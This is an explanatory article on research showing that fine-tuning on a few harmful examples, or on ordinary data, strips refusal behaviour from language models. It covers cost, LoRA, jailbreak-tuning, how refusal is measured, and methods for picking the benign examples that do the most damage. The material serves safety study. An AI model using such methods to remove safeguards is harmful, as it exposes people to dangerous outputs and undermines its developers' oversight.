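# Removal of safety training by fine-tuning, and what it leaves of a training attestation

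## Safety training, fine-tuning and how refusal is measured

A language model trained to decline harmful requests can lose most of that behaviour when someone trains it a little further on examples of complying with such requests. In the best-known experiment, ten examples were enough. Further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the behaviour, though by less. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported both effects in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which tested two models widely used at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

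The result matters to anyone who treats safety training as a reason to trust a model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that some developers have argued that a model should not count as high risk if its provider's safeguards stop it from answering high-risk requests. Anyone who accepts this argument relies on a statement about the past, either in the model's documentation or in an attestation, a signed record that ties a claim to a particular file. The statement can be true even if the model now in use answers requests that the original declined. How much it supports trust in the current model depends on who has been able to train the model since, and on what the original tests of refusal measured.

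### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it to do so in a shorter stage called post-training. Safety training, which is meant to make the model decline harmful requests, is usually part of post-training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes one version of safety training in detail.

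The team began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the answer the model should give. Training on such a pair raises the probability that the model assigns to the written answer. The full supervised set contained 27,540 examples, covering both helpfulness and safety. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the team switched to preference data because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

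In the preference stage an annotator writes a prompt, compares answers that the model has produced and picks the safest. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety combined, and used them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Where annotators preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training reduces

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

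The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict.

Touvron and colleagues found that training on more safety data made models more cautious. They trained six variants on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, adding between none and all of about 0.1 million safety samples. As the amount of safety data increased, scores on risky prompts improved sharply, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size.

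Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The clearest figures are for Olmo 3, a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than one per cent as many. Most of that post-training concerned mathematics, code, chat and following instructions. According to a data table reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of 2.15 million supervised examples (5 per cent) and about 27,000 of 260,000 preference pairs (10 per cent). If safety examples are roughly as long as the others, they make up well under a tenth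 of one per cent of the model's training text. The gap in training time is narrower. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and post-training about 9, though the 9 days include repeated runs of each stage to find good settings.

Safety-related training can begin during pretraining. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems during the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After post-training, these models chose the misaligned option in 13 per cent of multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act, compared with 35 per cent for models without the added text. The questions concern an AI's conduct towards its developers, so the results give little evidence of whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Safety training is still usually a short stage near the end of training.

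### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in the models at issue here) that determine its output. Write θ for all the weights together, and suppose the dataset pairs prompts x with target answers y. One step of training is then

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ), where L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x; θ)

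L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the target answers a low probability. The gradient ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate η, and training repeats this over batches of examples. The supervised stage of safety training uses the same procedure. A dataset of refusals and a dataset of compliant answers to harmful requests differ only in the target answers y.

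L has no term for what the model learned before, so a training step that improves the new answers can spoil an old behaviour without increasing the loss. Researchers had known this problem for years before 2023 as catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another tends to get worse at the first, because both tasks use the same weights. Qi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues for it. Touvron and colleagues saw a mild case while building Llama 2-Chat, when one version, trained only on samples from its immediate predecessor, became worse at rhyming poems. They added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which, by their account, fixed the problem. Developers who control the whole process can keep old examples in the training data in this way, but someone who fine-tunes the released model does not have to.

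Forgetting explains the loss of refusal better after benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary task data with no harmful content, than after harmful fine-tuning, which uses examples of compliance with harmful requests. In the benign case the loss is a side effect, but harmful fine-tuning trains the model to comply, so forgetting isn't needed to explain the result. The older work gave no reason to expect that so few examples would be enough, or that compliance would spread to kinds of request absent from the data. Even for benign data, Qi and colleagues left the cause open, since fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may also upset the balance that safety training struck between helpfulness and caution.

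Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, cuts the cost by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A model consists largely of weight matrices. For one matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so that their product has the same shape as W. The shared inner dimension r, the rank, sets how many numbers there are to train. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* uses typical sizes in its example

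For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. By the formula in that 2023 paper, LoRA with a rank r of 8 trains r × (rows + columns) numbers, here 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original matrix.

Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each adapted version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can keep BA as a small separate file or add it into W, which yields a full set of weights of the same shape as before. If the user keeps BA separate, the original file stays bit for bit as the developer published it, but the model that answers is different.

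### Three kinds of access

Whether someone can take such a step depends on their access. A user who can only send prompts may find a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusals, but this doesn't change the weights, so the developer's tests still apply to the model that everyone else uses.

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights and trains a private copy on data that the customer uploads. The customer controls little of the training. In their GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Qi and colleagues could set only the number of passes over the data. According to Stanford HAI, by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customisation or had announced plans for it.

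Open weights are model parameters that the developer publishes for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, train it further with any method and data they choose, and share the result without the developer knowing.

Stanford HAI concluded that hosted fine-tuning brings closed models much closer to open ones in risk, and that policy should put less weight on the distinction. The finding that a few examples undid refusals in both strongly supports the first claim. But the argument leaves out that a provider can screen the uploaded data, mix its own safety examples into the training, test the tuned copy and withdraw it. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded. Qi and colleagues also noted that some mitigations may work better where the provider keeps control.

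### Measuring refusal

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching each answer for stock phrases of apology or refusal. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it does not distinguish harmful answers from useless ones.

Qi and colleagues measured the content of the answers instead. They wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 against the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 0.3 per cent in one of their tests, or one request out of 330. An answer rated 4 doesn't raise the rate, just as a refusal doesn't, so they also reported the average rating.

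Attack success rate is the usual figure in work on jailbreaks, and covers several different quantities. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it as the share of requests for which at least one of up to K answers passes as a success. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

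1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a single attempt succeeds against a model 1 per cent of the time, at least one of 90 independent attempts against the same model will succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open-weight models with attacks that translate a request into languages with little training data. Phrase matching counted 96.0 per cent of the cases as successes, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, described below, counted 2.7 per cent. Of the 50 final answers they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is plainly not harmful. They did not check the stricter judge against human ratings, so 2.7 per cent is only an estimate.

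StrongREJECT is both a set of 313 prohibited requests and a method of scoring the answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because earlier tests gave credit for any answer that was not a refusal. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With f = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

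score = (1 − f) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Refusals and compliant answers with no useful content both score 0. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Most of those answers came from jailbreaks of models with their safety training intact, so the comparison only partly applies to fine-tuned models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the judge receives only the request and the final answer, so harmful material in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering would go uncounted.

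The baseline rate of harmful answers depends on how it is measured. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with no jailbreak and ordinary random sampling. The StrongREJECT-style judge rated at least one answer as successful for half of the requests, but had found no successful answers in the main test without a jailbreak. Picking the best of 100 answers magnifies the judge's mistakes, and some of the answers were incoherent. Still, Qi and colleagues switched random sampling off to reduce noise, and a model that refuses under that condition may occasionally comply in normal use. A rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning is best measured against a baseline taken with the same requests, judge, sampling and number of attempts.

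A model that refuses everything also scores well on tests that use only harmful requests. Touvron and colleagues therefore counted false refusals, cases in which Llama 2-Chat declined a legitimate request over an irrelevant safety concern. The rate was about 0.05 per cent on ordinary prompts and much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. False refusals became more common as the share of safety data grew.

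The opposite error matters more for fine-tuning, because a broken model also stops refusing. If training damages a model so badly that it produces nonsense, phrase matching will count its safeguards as gone, while a judge that scores content may count it as having become safe. Souly and colleagues separated willingness from ability by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to remove its refusals, so any fall in the score had to come from ability. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

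Qi and colleagues found that longer training on a benign dataset did not always raise the harmfulness rate further, probably because the overtrained model had become worse at answering any request, harmful or not. So a fall in harmful answers after more training does not show that refusal has come back, and a study needs a separate test on ordinary tasks to distinguish restored refusal from lost ability. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models kept their abilities on ordinary tasks and did slightly better than the originals on a few, so damage to the models does not explain the loss of refusals.

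## Experiments that train on a few harmful examples

In October 2023, three groups of researchers published experiments with the same design. Each group took a model that refused harmful requests, trained it briefly on a small set of such requests paired with compliant answers, and tested it on harmful requests outside the training set. Qi and colleagues used the fewest examples.

### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

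Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples. Each example paired a harmful request with an answer that fulfilled it, and they checked by hand that every example was harmful. They tested both models on their 330 requests, none of which appeared in the training data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The original and fine-tuned models received the same introductory instructions in testing, so any change in the answers had to come from the training.

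Before training, 6 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 330 answers received the worst rating, a harmfulness rate of 1.8 per cent. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 293 answers received it (88.8 per cent). Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 1 such answer (0.3 per cent) to 165 (50.0 per cent) with ten examples and 265 (80.3 per cent) with fifty. Increasing the number of examples from fifty to 100 made almost no difference to the Llama model, which gave 264 such answers, and little to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reached 91.8 per cent. The number of passes over the data also mattered little in the 100-example runs.

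The average ratings help to show what happened to the requests that Llama-2-7b-Chat did not fully answer after ten examples. The average over all 330 answers was 3.58. If half of them scored 5, the other half averaged

(3.58 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 2.16

GPT-4's instructions define a score of 2 as an answer that offers only a warning or general, inoffensive information. After training on ten examples, the model therefore complied fully with half of the requests, and its answers to the other half were, on average, close to refusals.

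The low starting rates partly reflect the choice of requests. Qi and colleagues left out tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, which OpenAI's policy also restricted, because OpenAI's models already answered most such requests. The 330 requests cover subjects on which the safety training had worked, so they are the right ones for measuring its loss.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability fell a little after training on 100 harmful examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model rates answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10, dropped from 8.00 to 7.46. Llama-2-70b-chat, a much larger model than the 7b version in the experiment, scores 6.86 on the same test.

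### What five training steps amount to

The ten-example run on Llama-2-7b-Chat took five training steps. Each step used all ten examples together, and the run went over them five times. Leaving aside the refinements that a practical optimiser adds, the final weights were

θ₅ = θ₀ − η (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

where θ₀ stands for Meta's published weights, η for the learning rate, and gₜ for the gradient of the loss on the ten examples after t steps. Over the whole run the model processed 50 answers, ten different ones five times each.

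Meta's safety data for Llama 2-Chat came to about 100,000 samples. A single pass over them would process 2,000 times as many examples as the attack did and take 10,000 steps in batches of ten. The true ratio is larger, because Touvron and colleagues trained for safety in several stages. They used supervised examples, then reinforcement learning, then safety context distillation. In this third stage, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

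This is a fair comparison of effort, but a poor measure of how much of the model changed. A single step can alter all 7 billion weights, so at a high enough learning rate five steps may change a model a lot. The attack also had an easier task, since it only had to make the model answer everything, while safety training had to make it refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, including those that look dangerous. But a record of safety training documents effort, so it could truthfully list 0.1 million examples and several rounds of training for a model that, five steps later, complies fully with half of the test requests.

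### Other models, larger models and cost

Qi and colleagues tested one model from each of two developers. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested eight chat models from five organisations, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 examples, using about one hour of computing on one graphics processor. They then gave the models 200 requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects excluded from the training data. People checked the responses that remained after an automatic filter, because a model sometimes opens with a refusal and then answers anyway.

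The eight models complied with between 0 and 25.5 per cent of the requests before the extra training, and with between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent afterwards. The starting figures differ because the developers had prepared their models differently. Both Llama 2 models began at 0.0 per cent, while the two Vicuna models began at 18.0 and 8.0 per cent. *IterAlign* (2024) reports that Vicuna's makers trained it only on conversations that users had shared and did no preference training. Yang and colleagues list 125,000 safety examples for Vicuna, but these were probably ordinary conversations. The Llama results are the best evidence for the loss of safety training, since those models had received the most of it.

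Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The table sets their figures beside those of Qi and colleagues.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, worst-rated answers (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7b-Chat, worst-rated answers (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-13B-Chat, answers that comply (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% | not tested |
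| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| 500 | not tested | not tested | 100.0% |
| 2,000 | not tested | not tested | 100.0% |

The last column counts any compliant answer, which is easier to reach than the worst of five ratings, so the levels are not comparable across the two papers. Both papers show a similar pattern, though, with most of the change happening within the first 50 examples, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo within the first ten.

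The change also extended to other languages and to longer conversations. Yang and colleagues trained only on single questions and answers in English, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with the same requests rose from 19.5 to 98.5 per cent in Chinese and from 19.0 to 92.5 per cent in French. Of 30 conversations that began with an unsafe answer, 28 were still unsafe at the second turn. Two annotators rated the harm in the Llama model's answers on a five-grade scale and put 76 per cent in the most severe grade and 18 per cent in the next.

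The models' average performance on ordinary tasks changed little. Across six standard tests of skills including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, each model's average score changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Scores on individual tests changed more, from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell as the number of harmful examples grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the gains came from removing restrictions imposed by safety training, but they did not test this.

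Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, extended the result to a larger model and a cheaper method. They applied LoRA to a compressed copy of Meta's weights on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. On their own test set of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95 per cent) and the modified model refused 5. The modified model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public list.

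Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, lost less than one point on each test under the same treatment.

Lermen and colleagues withheld the modified weights, the dataset and the exact method to limit misuse, so their paper is evidence about cost and model size but not about how few examples are enough. They also tested a simple jailbreak that requires no training. Under this jailbreak, the original Llama models still refused between 35 and 55 per cent of AdvBench requests, while the modified 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models refused none.

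### How well the GPT-4 judge agrees with people

The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo depend on GPT-4's ratings. In one of two checks on these ratings, Qi and colleagues ran other automatic tools on the same answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten examples, three classifiers built to detect toxic or explicit language flagged between 1.5 and 10.3 per cent of answers. These classifiers mostly miss subjects such as fraud and malware, which a model can discuss in polite language. Phrase matching counted 77.0 per cent of the answers as compliant, compared with 88.8 per cent under GPT-4's ratings. Its count was lower partly because some answers gave full instructions but added a warning that the act was illegal, which contained a phrase on the refusal list. Phrase matching can therefore undercount compliance in fine-tuned models, although it tends to overcount successful jailbreaks. Lermen and colleagues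 relied mainly on phrase matching, but for the 70-billion-parameter model on their own test set, a person also read every answer, and they reported the higher of the two refusal counts.

The second check used people. Four of the paper's authors rated answers by the same rules as GPT-4, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

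A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over 400 answers, κ was 0.539 on the five-point scale, which is moderate agreement, and 0.792 when the scores were reduced to harmful or not harmful, with the dividing line at 3.

The second figure is good, but the harmfulness rate uses a cutoff of 5, and neither figure measures agreement at that cutoff. All the answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the check does not cover the Llama results. The raters also weren't fully independent of the judge, because GPT-4's written reasons helped them resolve three of seven disagreements in an earlier round meant to settle how to apply the rules. These limits don't cast doubt on a rise from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, but they make small differences, such as that between 87.0 and 88.8, unsafe to interpret.

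### The wider test of 2026

Each of the 2023 papers tried a few training recipes on models that are now old. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, asked instead how bad the result can get when an attacker searches for a good recipe. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five versions with added defences. They ran nine attacks on each model, of which six train on harmful data, two train on harmless data, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

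For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model that starts at 45 per cent may fall to 40.5. When they removed the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score had fallen from 59 per cent on MMLU-Pro to 18.

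All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A model that never refuses, and whose answers all rate 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, scores 0.75. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which uses fine-tuning to make a model susceptible to a jailbreak, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. An attacker gains little from this more elaborate method, since plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

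The components of the score show how completely refusal gave way. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10 per cent of requests and scored 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula gives

0.90 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 ≈ 0.85

which matches the average that Hossain and colleagues report for the model. They put the pretrained-only version of the same model, which had never had safety training, through the same attacks, and it also refused 10 per cent. After the attacks, how often the two models refused no longer showed which of them had been through safety training.

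Results for the Qwen3 family differed slightly. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained version refused 15 per cent of requests after the attacks, compared with 9 per cent for the pretrained-only version, and its harmful answers were also slightly worse. At 8 billion parameters, the gap in refusals was only one percentage point. Hossain and colleagues say only that post-training may add some resistance in this family. In the Llama family, the difference in overall scores was in the opposite direction, because post-training had made the models better at answering all kinds of requests.

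There is less evidence for larger models. With 64 harmful examples and 30 trials per model, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. Hossain and colleagues call these trials preliminary. The results agree with the 2023 result on Llama 2-Chat 70B, and neither suggests that size protects a model. Even less data may be enough, since a 2026 report claimed that training on a single unlabelled prompt undid a model's safety training.

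The scores depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers a second time with a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT ratings. The average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and for Qwen3-4B from 0.76 to 0.62, but the comparisons between pretrained and post-trained versions came out the same way. Across their attacks, rises in the StrongREJECT score correlated only moderately (0.54) with rises on the test built by Qi and colleagues. Keeping the best of 40 trials also biases the scores upward, because it favours trials whose answers the judge happened to overrate. A threshold such as 0.74 is best read as "most requests get a specific and convincing answer", with a margin of at least 0.1 either way.

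Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more burdensome. The evidence on refusal in the models tested so far fits this claim, and no undefended model in these experiments is a counterexample. Applying it to every possible model and safeguard is still an extrapolation.

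### Lost refusal and dangerous knowledge

A model that answers a harmful request after fine-tuning has stopped refusing, but that does not show it can provide dangerous information. The experiments only partly settle whether it can.

These experiments show that the content of the answers came from the original model. A hundred examples of the kind that Yang and colleagues used contain roughly 17,000 words of answers, and none of them dealt with the three subjects in the test. Qi and colleagues used ten examples that contained no harmful material and only trained the model to be obedient. After this training, the harmfulness rate reached 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Data of this kind cannot teach a model about malware or fraud. The finding fits the evidence reviewed by Casper and colleagues that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining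 and that later training has trouble removing it.

The experiments do not show that the answers were correct or useful. Detailed instructions that would fail in practice can get full marks from both GPT-4 and a StrongREJECT judge. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that judging how realistic and practical the harms are would take experts in each subject. They report that some answers were practical, including working links to explicit websites, but this is weak evidence about the answers on weapons or serious cybercrime.

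The test requests widen the gap. Qi and colleagues' categories include political campaigning, adult content and tailored financial advice, where the objection is to how the answer might be used and the information is often easy to find. According to Lermen and colleagues, AdvBench has few requests about large-scale risks such as biological weapons, and 24 of its 520 instructions are slight variations on a single request about explosives. Their own test set included more requests about weapons, but it too measured only whether the model refused. They judged the misuse risk from the models of the time to be limited and were more concerned about more capable future models.

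General tests such as MMLU also don't establish how much a model knows about a dangerous subject. They show that fine-tuning did not damage the model, so it probably still knows whatever it knew about the subject before. Measuring that knowledge requires a test on the subject itself, given to a version of the model that no longer refuses. Without one, a high harmfulness rate can come from a model with expert knowledge or from one that writes fluent, confident nonsense.

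## Experiments that train on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to summarise their documents or do better at one task, and their data contain nothing harmful. If refusal weakens as a side effect, neither they nor anyone who later receives the model has a reason to look for the change.

### Ordinary instruction data

For their third experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used public datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Dolly, from Databricks, has about 15,000 general questions and answers. LLaVA-Instruct has questions and answers about images, so for that run they connected the Llama model to an image encoder. They trained for one pass through each dataset and followed Meta's fine-tuning guide for the Llama model.

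| Model | Harmless dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standard system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Across all of Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent depending only on the system prompt.

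Fine-tuning on harmless data raised each model's harmfulness rate to between a quarter and a little over a third of the rate that ten harmful examples produced, and it took far more training. The version of Dolly that Qi and colleagues released has 14,624 examples, so one pass in the recommended batches of 128 takes 115 steps. Training on the ten harmful examples took five steps, although the higher learning rate in that run made each step larger.

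The average ratings show a second difference. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers averaged 1.79 on the five-point scale. The answers that did not get the worst rating therefore averaged

(1.79 − 0.161 × 5) / (1 − 0.161) = 1.17

where 1 is the lowest possible rating. The corresponding figure after ten harmful examples was 2.16. After harmless training the model still refused most requests outright and answered a minority of them in full. The minority was not a random one, as some of the 11 categories of request lost much more protection than others.

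When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommends, the harmfulness rate rose further. They suggest that larger and less stable updates move the weights further from their safety-trained values. Smaller batches also mean more updates in each pass through the data. A cautious user can therefore limit the damage, but the results in the table already come from cautious settings.

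Adding safety examples to the data helped only modestly. Qi and colleagues mixed pairs of harmful requests and refusals into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 pairs, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent. The same method worked much better against harmful data, where adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. One reason may be that safety examples made up half of the harmful mixture but at most about 2 per cent of the Alpaca one.

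### How much the scores vary between runs

Each figure in the table comes from one training run and one round of testing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such figures vary when nothing of substance changes. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on equal amounts of Dolly and Alpaca data, training each model on each dataset five times and changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and other chance elements. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test covering 44 kinds of risk, and measured the share that each fulfilled.

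All four pairings became substantially more compliant, so the effect does not depend on a lucky run, but its size varies. In the widest case, Llama copies trained for four passes on the same Dolly data fulfilled from 73 to 82 per cent of requests, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. A pass mark of 78 per cent would have passed some of these copies and failed others, although they differ only in their random seed. Repeated tests of the same copy also gave different results, generally with a wider spread for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

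Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a model fulfils each of n requests with probability p, independently, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 440 requests, the standard error of a safety score is 2.4 percentage points if the model has a 50% chance of complying with each request, and 0.5 points if that chance is 1%. Scores are therefore more stable for a model that refuses almost everything than for one that has partly lost its refusals. Random sampling explains only part of the variation, because the scores of the five copies still differed when Fraser and colleagues switched it off. A safety score for one copy is therefore only weak evidence about another, even if both went through identical training.

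The paper leaves some doubt about how much safety training these models started with. It describes both as instruction-tuned, but links to the names Meta and Mistral use for their pretrained versions. Fraser and colleagues also used general-purpose data, and they list the effect of domain-specific data as an open question. But they cite a 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues, who found that training Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, weakened its safety. In their title, Lyu and colleagues credit the prompt template, the fixed wording around a user's question, with a "crucial role" in keeping models aligned.

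Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself does the damage, whatever the data contain. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions, had the Llama model write its own answers, and trained the model on those. Harmfulness ended far lower than after training on the original answers. On Dolly, it fell below the starting level after one pass and finished only slightly above it. Compressing the model, adding LoRA and training on thousands of examples was evidently not enough to remove refusals; the answers also had to differ from what the model would have written itself.

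However, when Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell below the original model's. The training log recorded a safety evaluation, and they infer that OpenAI had added safeguards. The result is good news for customers of that service, but it can't show how training on the data changed the weights.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

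In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson looked for the harmless examples that weaken safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues describe one of the team's two methods in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). The team recorded the model's internal activity on 100 harmful examples and on every example in a harmless dataset. They then ranked the harmless examples by their cosine similarity to the harmful ones, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on only the 100 top-ranked examples significantly weakened its refusals. The top-ranked examples from Alpaca were mostly answers written as lists, and Fraser and colleagues add that mathematical formats also ranked among the most damaging.

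The other method compares gradients, and a short calculation shows why it should work. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a harmless example z, and g_h the gradient of the loss on a harmful request paired with a compliant answer. One training step on z moves the weights by −η g_z. For a small step, the loss on the harmful pair becomes approximately

L_h(θ − η g_z) ≈ L_h(θ) − η (g_h · g_z)

If the gradients for a harmless example and a harmful answer point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the example lowers the loss on the harmful answer. The model becomes more likely to give that answer without having been trained on it. He et al. scored each example by how much more its gradient resembled those of harmful examples than those of safe ones.

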